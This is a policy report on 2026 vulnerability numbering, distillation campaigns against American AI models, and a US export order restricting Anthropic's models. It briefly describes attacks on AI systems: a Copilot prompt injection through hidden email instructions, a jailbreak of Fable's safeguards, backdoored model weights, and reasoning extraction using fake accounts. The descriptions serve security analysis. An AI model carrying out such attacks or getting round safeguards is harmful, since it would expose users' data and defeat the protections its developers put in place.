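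In September CISA published a plan for a "Quality Era" of the CVE programme, which covers how CISA runs the programme, who takes part, the data systems and the content of the records. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts who spoke to CyberScoop liked the aims but doubted the plan. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck wanted CISA to publish figures on the CVE list's current quality, many of which it could already measure.

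The most serious objection came from Tom Alrich, who works on identifiers for commercial software. He said that a large and growing share of new CVE records contain no machine-readable software identifier. For those flaws, even a company with a complete SBOM has to compare product names by hand, which was already slow before AI lengthened the list of known flaws. Governments that ask suppliers for SBOMs therefore have good reason to press for better CVE records too.

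### Whether a model can have a CVE number

Flaws in software that loads, runs or connects a model can clearly receive CVE identifiers, as the PyTorch flaw did, and so can flaws in some products built on a model. In 2025, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant received the identifier CVE-2025-32711. It let an attacker steal a user's data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The flaw arose from how Microsoft had combined the model with the user's files and messages, and Microsoft could fix it.

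There is no settled rule on whether a weakness in a model's own weights should get a CVE number. The programme's AI working group has drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should get numbers, which covers unsafe model files and prompt injection (hidden instructions of the kind used against Copilot). The group told the CVE Board that most problems arise in applications, not in models. That is probably true of the problems people report today, but it doesn't settle how to handle flaws in the models.

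A CVE record names a product, the affected versions and, ideally, a version that fixes the flaw. A backdoor in a particular set of weights could fit this format reasonably well, because the file has a publisher and a hash. A jailbreak fits badly, because the same wording may work on a dozen companies' models, succeed only some of the time, and stop working after an unannounced update. The programme could end up with thousands of CVE numbers for behaviour that no vendor can fully remove.

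The gap would affect the hypothetical search for a hidden trigger in a popular base model. Ordinary vulnerability scanners would not look for the backdoored model if it had no CVE number. Canada could share the model's hash through AIS, but the hash would not match any adapted version. If the original model had a CVE number, the allies could also apply that number to models derived from it, provided that vendors had recorded where their models came from. This is a good reason for the CVE programme to number backdoored weights even if it leaves out jailbreaks.

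### One system or several

The case for a single CVE list is that two names for one flaw cause confusion. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told The Register that rival systems create "split-standards", which defeat the purpose of having one reference for each flaw. If Europe and America gave the same flaw different names, a scanner could report it twice, or a company could fix the flaw under one name and think the other entry was still open. Researchers would also have to decide where to report flaws.

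CISA also argues that it should be in charge because private organisations face conflicts of interest, whereas it answers to the American public for protecting critical infrastructure. This is a fair point against handing the list to a company, but it is less persuasive to a Dutch or Japanese user, who cannot vote in American elections and depends on a contract that even the board may not read. Allor says at least three countries outside the EU have complained about the arrangement.

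On the other side, Brian Behlendorf, a veteran open-source developer, argued on the day of the rescue that critical infrastructure should not rely on American funding. He compared the solution to RAID, which spreads data across several disks so that it survives when one fails (Behlendorf, 2025, in *CVE program averts swift end*). Because the disks work together on one set of data, the comparison suggests having several organisations that can each issue and publish CVE numbers in a common format, with enough money and staff to carry on if one drops out.

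The Institute for Security and Technology proposes something close to this, a global catalogue that several governments would fund and govern. Many of the parts already exist, since authorities in many countries issue vulnerability numbers and ENISA runs a public database. Shared control would be slower, and governments could argue about who pays or whether to admit rivals. But the catalogue needs few central decisions, and a budget dispute would do less damage if no single government could stop the numbering.

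Indicators are different, because nobody needs a single official list of them. Feeds overlap so little that an ally with the staff to sort them gains more from several than from one, but this also makes one feed a poor substitute for another. If AIS closed, a European agency could switch to MISP the same day and still lose most of the indicators it used to receive, because the American platform that supplied them would not be connected to the agency's MISP server. To make the channels replaceable, allies would have to persuade the largest contributors to send the same indicators to a second hub before the first one fails. An American company would have the 2015 Act's protection when sending them only if the Act were in force and the hub were not part of a foreign government.

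The EU may soon have to choose between the shared CVE numbers for software flaws and its own identifiers. CSO Online reports that discussions have begun about amending the Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA-managed identifier instead of CVE. If each European identifier keeps a link to the matching CVE number, companies will barely notice the change. But if the two lists diverge, an American manufacturer could have to report a flaw to ENISA under one identifier and warn its customers about it under another.

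## Attacks that AI companies see first

When someone copies an AI model by sending it questions, usually only the company that runs the model can see it happening, whereas many organisations can detect a break-in and share an indicator of it. Since early 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported copying through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the three companies object to outsiders doing it without permission and on a large scale, often through fake accounts.

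A single question in a distillation campaign can look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request for careful data analysis, which any honest customer might make. The request becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A government that intercepted one of those messages would learn almost nothing, so it depends on the company to notice and report the pattern.

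### What the companies counted

OpenAI began raising the problem privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). It soon made the accusation public, and in February 2026 it sent a memo on the subject to a US House committee. OpenAI wrote in the memo, quoted by The News, that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Google identified more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign to copy the reasoning of its Gemini model, and said its systems had recognised the attack in real time.

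Anthropic published much larger numbers on 23 February. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to the Chinese laboratory MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 (less than 1%) to DeepSeek, whose app governments had rushed to restrict.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added new counts for five companies. The daily averages in this table are each total divided by the number of days.

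| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high, perhaps only because Anthropic measured DeepSeek during a busy fortnight. The totals also mix different uses. For example, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

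Anthropic's count of exchanges linked to Alibaba, the e-commerce company behind the Qwen models, rose quickly. In an earlier letter to American lawmakers, reported by Lawfare, Anthropic counted 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June. If both counts are complete, at least 122 million more followed in the next eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day. That rate is possible, since Anthropic recorded a peak of nearly 3 million a day, but it may also have linked more accounts to Alibaba after it wrote the letter.

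OpenAI's next disclosure, on 30 September, described attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the working a model does before it answers. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) reports 16,000 requests across 4,000 accounts. These numbers are far smaller than Anthropic's, but OpenAI counted only one kind of request, so the figures don't show which company lost more.

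### Naming the culprit

Anthropic says it identified the three companies in February "with high confidence". It compared network addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and the attackers' infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same behaviour on their services. Data from the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

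This sort of evidence would convince an investigator who could see the records, but outsiders can't see them because Anthropic has published only its conclusions. OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot has the same weakness. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI had offered no hard evidence for the link. Publishing more would help the accused respond, but it would also help attackers learn what to hide next time.

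Google was more cautious about whom it blamed. Google (2026) referred to "private sector entities all over the world" and named none. Two months later, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, cited Google's threat research when he told the House committee that all major American AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. An ally that heard only the testimony would not know that Google had described the problem as worldwide.

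The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. None of the three named in February had replied when TechInformed published its account, and Alibaba had not answered the Global Times in June. But China's embassy in Washington called the American claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and China's commerce ministry called them "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that Beijing has also threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models.

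### Other people's secrets

Anthropic's investigators also found that some of the Chinese companies had been sending Anthropic their own customers' data. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic and returned Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model. A business that listed Kimi in its AI bill of materials would have had a false entry and no easy way to discover the error.

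The forwarded material included footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, which a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military had loaded to study one person's movements. DeepSeek forwarded working login details for a Russian government database, which came from someone handling data for an agency linked to the defence ministry. The phone and AI company Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations to Claude, including names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people writing in at least a dozen languages. Many of these people had reached Xiaomi's models through services popular in the United States and Europe.

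Anthropic therefore held material that an intelligence service might spend years trying to collect. It says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which lets the company choose which authorities receive it. A European government might want its intelligence service to see the Russian login details and its privacy regulator to see the Xiaomi records, but it has no general right to either.

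Privacy also limits what Anthropic should hand over. The people involved did not agree to let Anthropic or the FBI read those conversations. Investigators can often share an account's network address and payment pattern without the text of its messages, but the text may be the best proof of what the account was for.

### From the company to its rivals

Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". One way laboratories share information is through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. OpenAI has confirmed that it takes part in the forum's information-sharing on distillation, according to theslop-news.pages.dev, an obscure website whose article relies partly on unnamed sources.

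Competing AI companies need one another's warnings because attackers look for the weakest target. Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees give up on Anthropic's best public model, Fable, and switch to an older Claude model and another American company's top model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. Better defences at one company can therefore mean more attacks on others, which gives the best-defended company the least reason to warn them.

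The same article reports that the companies are unsure what antitrust law allows them to share and want clearer guidance from the government. Competitors can usually warn each other about fraud, but an agreement about whom to serve is riskier. If Anthropic sends OpenAI a list of accounts that used stolen credit cards, OpenAI can check the list and decide for itself. If the two companies agree not to sell to a certain reseller, the reseller could call that a boycott, especially if it also has honest customers. The 2015 Act's protection may not cover every distillation case, because the Act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service.

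A company also has commercial reasons to keep quiet. From a full report, its rivals would learn which abilities attackers wanted most, how many fake accounts got past the company's checks, and how it caught them.

Companies may share less if their own defences start to work. On 20 November OpenAI announced that, in its internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning had succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). Anthropic reported in October that its measures had reduced the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. Neither result covers conversations that someone else has recorded and sold. SenseTime, a Chinese company that Anthropic also named in September, used transcripts from outside data vendors, and such sales produce no suspicious traffic for the model's owner to detect.

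### From Washington to its allies

In an April memo from the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, the White House accused "foreign entities, principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry Chinese laboratories. Anthropic later called Alibaba's campaign brazen because it came just weeks after the White House's promise. But by Anthropic's own dates, the campaign began on 22 April, the day before Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported the memo. Alibaba's decision to continue the campaign after the warning is better evidence that it was not deterred.

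On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory that named the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu and StepFun. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said that since at least late 2024 the companies had obtained billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

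The agencies' list differs slightly from Anthropic's, which includes SenseTime and Xiaomi but not StepFun. The overlap is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the agencies may have relied on records from Anthropic and the other companies.

The agencies also said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, a conclusion that would be hard to draw from the companies' records alone. That judgement may rest on secret intelligence, but allies who see only the published text cannot tell, as with a tearline.

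The State Department sent a cable asking diplomats around the world to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation" of American models with their foreign counterparts, according to TechRadar. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A diplomat's warning can prepare a foreign minister for American sanctions or a request for support, but it does not help an AI company in Paris or Seoul recognise an attack on its own model.

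No allied agency signed the September advisory. NSA lists only the three American agencies, although six months earlier it had signed the AI supply-chain guidance with seven foreign agencies. The reported victims were all American, so Washington may not have asked allies to sign. Allies may also have been unwilling to accuse six companies on evidence they had not seen.

Allies could help trace the people behind these attacks if they had better information. Most of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts that Moonshot used to forward requests appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Those locations could be false, but police in the two countries are better placed than Anthropic to find out who rented the servers or opened the accounts. They would need the addresses and payment records, which neither the cable nor a public advisory is likely to contain.

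### Five proposed or promised channels

Governments and companies have put forward several ways to move such information faster. They differ mainly in who would be allowed to receive it.

| Channel | Who would receive what | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US information-sharing centre for AI | American companies and agencies: warnings about attacks on AI systems | In the government's plan since July 2025, with no known opening |
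| AI threat fusion centre | American AI developers: sensitive intelligence on misuse. The US government: what developers see | A proposal |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Participating organisations: lessons from confidential incident reports. Everyone: tests and detection rules | A draft open for comment |
| UK-Canada partnership | The two governments: information on AI risks, some of it secret | Announced in October, building on work since 2024 |
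| Paris Call | Probably the signatories: alerts about serious incidents | Signed in November, with no known alert |

An information-sharing and analysis centre collects warnings from one industry and circulates them among its members. WaterISAC does this for American water utilities. Its *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) passed on the September advisory two days after it came out, although water companies can do little about distillation. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Such a centre could give rival companies a neutral place to report attacks, under rules that antitrust lawyers had approved in advance. But the plan describes a service for American critical infrastructure, so a foreign government would still have to wait for an American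 agency to pass the warnings on.

Hersman (2026), a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for an AI threat fusion centre that would give companies more sensitive information. Hersman is less concerned with distillation than with people who might use AI to develop biological weapons. Companies already have channels for reporting cyber attacks, which are common. But biological misuse is rare, and what governments know about it is highly classified, so an AI developer may not know which requests to worry about. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has proposed a similar "federal fusion point".

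Hersman acknowledges that trust between Washington and the companies is low after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. A company may hesitate to describe its model's dangers to a government that can respond by taking the model off the market. Allies would face another obstacle because any secret report the centre produced would come under originator control.

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would depend much less on governments. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that more than 120 technology organisations in an alliance convened by Nvidia announced it on 4 August. Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, notify any organisation affected, and jointly study what went wrong. No single company could control the findings. SAFE could then publish tests and detection rules that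 anyone, including a foreign agency, could use.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks reports of near misses would be most valuable, because nobody publishes them now. He points out that when an AI agent uses access it should not have had, there may be no software flaw to catalogue or patch, so the CVE list does not help. SAFE's focus on failures inside an organisation's own systems suits this problem better than it suits distillation, where the model often works as designed. Reporting would be voluntary, so a company that feared embarrassment could say nothing.

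Only the British and Canadian governments have promised to use an established channel for secrets. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits them to improving their information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Their AI institutes will exchange findings on new risks and consider joint tests and staff exchanges, and the two governments will work on compatible security standards. This partnership is the furthest along of the five, since both institutes already exist and have cooperated since 2024. But the companies that reported the distillation campaigns are American. Britain and Canada can exchange what those companies choose to tell them, but they need American consent to exchange anything they receive from the US government.

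The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has a wider membership and looser commitments. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and Google did not sign. The signatories agreed to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadline. Anthropic could in principle alert the French government without going through the US government, which none of the American proposals would allow. It is unclear whether a distillation campaign would count as a serious incident, and companies with that much discretion will probably report the cases they want governments to act on.

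### A security threat or ordinary competition

Anthropic argues that distillation is a security threat because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. In the company's own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied conversations contained little about them. Chinese laboratories could also pass such abilities to the country's military and intelligence services. Other models can lack safeguards too, since a laboratory can build one without them from scratch and users can train them out of an open model, but distillation lets the copier gain the abilities sooner and more cheaply.

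Nobody has published a good estimate of how much time distillation saves Chinese developers. Just Security argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi accepts that Moonshot's model owes something to Claude but calls this "nothing close to the whole story", and attributes many of the model's gains to its size. Counting exchanges cannot settle the question, because a million routine answers may teach a model less than a thousand well-chosen ones.

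Anthropic also cites distillation to defend American limits on chip sales. It says that China's rapid progress is wrongly taken as proof that the limits have failed, when much of that progress came from American models, and that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. These arguments are in tension, because if distillation provides powerful abilities at a fraction of the usual cost, as Anthropic also says, a laboratory needs fewer chips to catch up. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants restricted, which is another reason for allies to look for other evidence.

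Google calls this "a type of corporate espionage" and says it does not typically put ordinary users at risk. Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that distillation is a common technique and that the accusations are an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He is not neutral either, since Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later. He is right that the technique is common, but that does not excuse fake accounts or stolen cards.

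American companies have also built their models on other people's work. After Anthropic's February announcement, Fortune (2026) discussed how hard it is to separate theft from standard industry practice. The year before, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This history makes it harder to present the dispute to allies as one between creators and thieves, though it does not make Anthropic's complaint about Chinese companies wrong.

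An allied government could accept only part of the American case. Payment fraud is a crime almost everywhere, and secretly forwarding Europeans' conversations to another company probably breaks EU privacy law, whichever country the company comes from. The copying mainly costs American companies money. German and Korean businesses benefit from the cheap open models that copying helps produce, so Berlin and Seoul have less reason than Washington to punish the laboratories that make them.

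## When Washington cut allies off from frontier models

American AI companies sell some of the best tools for finding software flaws, and allied governments want them for defence. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreigners, including citizens of the other four Five Eyes countries, from using Anthropic's two newest models. It withdrew the order 18 days later, but allies still have to negotiate access to the most capable American models case by case. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited three months for access to one of them.

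### Why early access matters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates that model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable, the public version, has safeguards that block requests for dangerous hacking help. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders.

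Finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it, so such a model helps whoever has it first. Suppose a German company makes control software for power stations. With the model, it needs 60 days to find the worst flaws, fix them and get the fixes to its customers. Attackers will have an equally good model in 90 days. If the company starts today, it finishes with 30 days to spare. If it has to wait 90 days for access, it finishes on day 150, and attackers have 60 days to use the flaws against power stations, some of which may be American.

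*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the AI model Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test. American agencies were testing it for digital espionage as well as defence. Spying with such a model becomes harder if potential targets can use it to repair their own systems, so any government that has one has some reason to keep it to itself.

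### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

Ten days later, on a Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that stopped foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The restriction also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for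 everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says the method exposed only minor flaws, which weaker public models could also find. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and outsiders cannot weigh it against the government's evidence, which is not known to be public.

Accounts differ on what happened in the days before the order. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reports that an official told Axios the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and the company had declined. But the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable and approved its release. Both accounts could be true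 if different offices gave Anthropic different answers.

On Sunday 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff were due at the Commerce Department the next day, as G7 leaders began a summit in Evian, France. On 18 June members of Congress questioned Lutnick's use of export law in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo.

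Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June with a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption covered more than 100 American companies and agencies, as Park (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic’s Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs*. A French engineer could now use Mythos at an approved American power company, but not at a power company in France.

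Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new safeguard to block the reported method. Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic's foreign partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5.

### The letter and the licence

American export controls usually work through published rules about products, destinations and buyers. The Commerce Department can also use an "is-informed" letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for something the published rules allow without one. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A company that exports without the licence risks criminal and civil penalties.

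Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. A 2018 law lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Under the same rules, giving a foreign person controlled technology counts as an export even if both people are in San Francisco. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Lutnick mentioned deemed exports when he withdrew the controls, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

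To reach ordinary customers, the department also had to treat typing questions to a model over the internet as an export. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had found that using a program on someone else's server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but there is no known ruling on whether the order was legal.

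### Why allies were not exempt

The licence requirement applied to every foreign person, including those from allied countries. Lutnick said he feared military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern, so he could have exempted allies, or at least their cyber agencies. He is not known to have explained why he did not.

One possible reason is that someone elsewhere may be using an account in a friendly country, as seemed to happen with Moonshot's fake accounts. That is a good reason to check who is behind an account, but a weak reason to exclude a British government laboratory whose staff Anthropic already knew.

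Haste may explain more. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State and Defense Departments, which are the most likely to ask how a decision will affect allies, review ordinary licence applications, but the government does not need their formal approval for this kind of letter.

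### The "trusted partners" talks

The G7 leaders met from 15 to 17 June, while both models were off. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that the leaders had discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, from the ban (The Star, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). The partners would use American models to build stronger defences against rivals such as China. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes this argument as "pitched in Washington’s own language".

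Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, told the leaders and AI executives at a working lunch that "our financial systems are interconnected", The National reports. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped to coordinate closely with the American government. France worried that allies could lose tools they needed to protect energy, water and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026).

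The summit ended without an agreed scheme. In their joint statement, the leaders asked officials to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the meeting with the companies produced nothing conclusive.

The name is still used, but now for companies that Washington approves. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of that report, includes a White House official's reply that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

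The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership of the White House's trusted-partner programme as among the most sought-after in corporate America, although its rules are unclear to outsiders. In August, the administration finished its voluntary framework for testing models, but it had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

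As of December 2026 there is no known trusted-partner scheme that gives allied countries a standing right to use new American models.

### Who got access, and when

Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in "more than 15 countries", according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) gives the same number of countries for a planned expansion to 150 more organisations, so some organisations may still have been waiting for access. Those that had an earlier version of Mythos may have kept it, because Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models.

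| User | Before 12 June | During the order | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tested Fable's safeguards before release | No known exemption | No early access to Mythos 5.1; US objection to early testing dropped in October |
| EU institutions | Seeking access to Mythos | No access to Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 for ENISA by 10 September |
| Foreign organisations in Project Glasswing | Some had Mythos | No access to Mythos 5 | Still waiting for Mythos 5 when the order ended |
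| Approved American organisations | Some had Mythos | Mythos 5 from 26 June | Mythos 5.1 for some of them |

By 1 July the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, but was still negotiating for Mythos. Anthropic promised ENISA Mythos 5 three months before the agency received it, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA could not use.

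Britain had been better placed. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch. But in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

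The administration dropped the request within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give the British institute models before release. The reversal did not give the institute a right to the models, because British testing depends on the developers' voluntary cooperation.

The EU has a stronger legal position in one respect, because the AI Act lets its AI Office require access to general-purpose models to evaluate them and sets out when it may do so. RUSI contrasts this with the American executive order, under which a classified threshold determines which models the government sees first. But the EU's power is for checking whether a model complies with the Act, so it would not help a European water company that wanted to use a frontier model to search its own software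 for flaws.

### The Five Eyes: a warning and a pledge

On 22 June, while the order still applied, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that frontier AI would "fundamentally" change attack and defence within months. Muncaster (2026), in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, lists their advice to organisations:

- cut unnecessary access and outside connections
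- install security fixes faster
- deal with old and unsupported systems
- strengthen identity and access controls
- prepare for incidents and rehearse the response

The agencies also urged organisations to use AI to find vulnerabilities earlier. On that day the United States legally barred citizens of the other four countries from two of the strongest models for this work. The practical conflict was smaller than it appears, because other capable models were available and most of the advice does not require AI. Still, American cyber officials had signed joint advice on a threat while another part of their government was restricting one of the tools for countering it.

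The five countries' home affairs and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August and committed to work with industry on "enabling timely access to frontier models", according to their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026). They also discussed which model characteristics might call for extra government scrutiny, and shared lessons from national exercises on AI risks.

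A shared list of those characteristics could have prevented much of June's confusion, since allies would have known in advance what kind of model might trigger a restriction. But the ministers published no list and did not define "timely". They also could not guarantee access, because the Commerce Department decides on American export licences. The White House's request about the British institute was public within a month.

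### Security against dependence

The American case for control starts with Mythos's ability to find software flaws. Someone who uses it for an afternoon can keep a record of the flaws it finds, so closing their account the next day is too late. A head start for American defenders can also help allies, who run a great deal of American software. If an American company fixes its operating system before anyone else gets Mythos, a ministry in Tokyo that uses the system gets the same fix.

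Anthropic had itself strengthened this case by stressing how dangerous Mythos could be. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

The order is harder to defend than the general concern behind it. According to Anthropic, every model it tested could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the ban did not keep that ability from China. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's own testing centre, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that the department assesses models at CAISI. The two accounts are hard to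 reconcile without a published assessment.

Some observers suspected a political motive. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. He also found it absurd to favour selling advanced chips to China while denying Britain the best models.

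The cutoff itself matters more to allies than the motive for it. RUSI points out that they can lose a frontier model overnight if the United States wishes. Withdrawing the order did not change that. Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, told Axios that trusted partners should help set such controls, so that countries apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

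The settlement also gave Washington more information than its allies received. Anthropic promised designated parts of the US government earlier access to new models, quick notice of serious misuse, and its threat intelligence reports before publication. It announced no similar promises to other governments.

### How each remedy can weaken joint defence

If Washington keeps a model from allies for too long, it leaves flaws in systems that Americans also depend on. An attacker could enter an American bank through a European supplier that had no chance to find its own weaknesses. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued more generally before NATO's July summit in Ankara that allies can use every capability their adversaries can, provided they move first.

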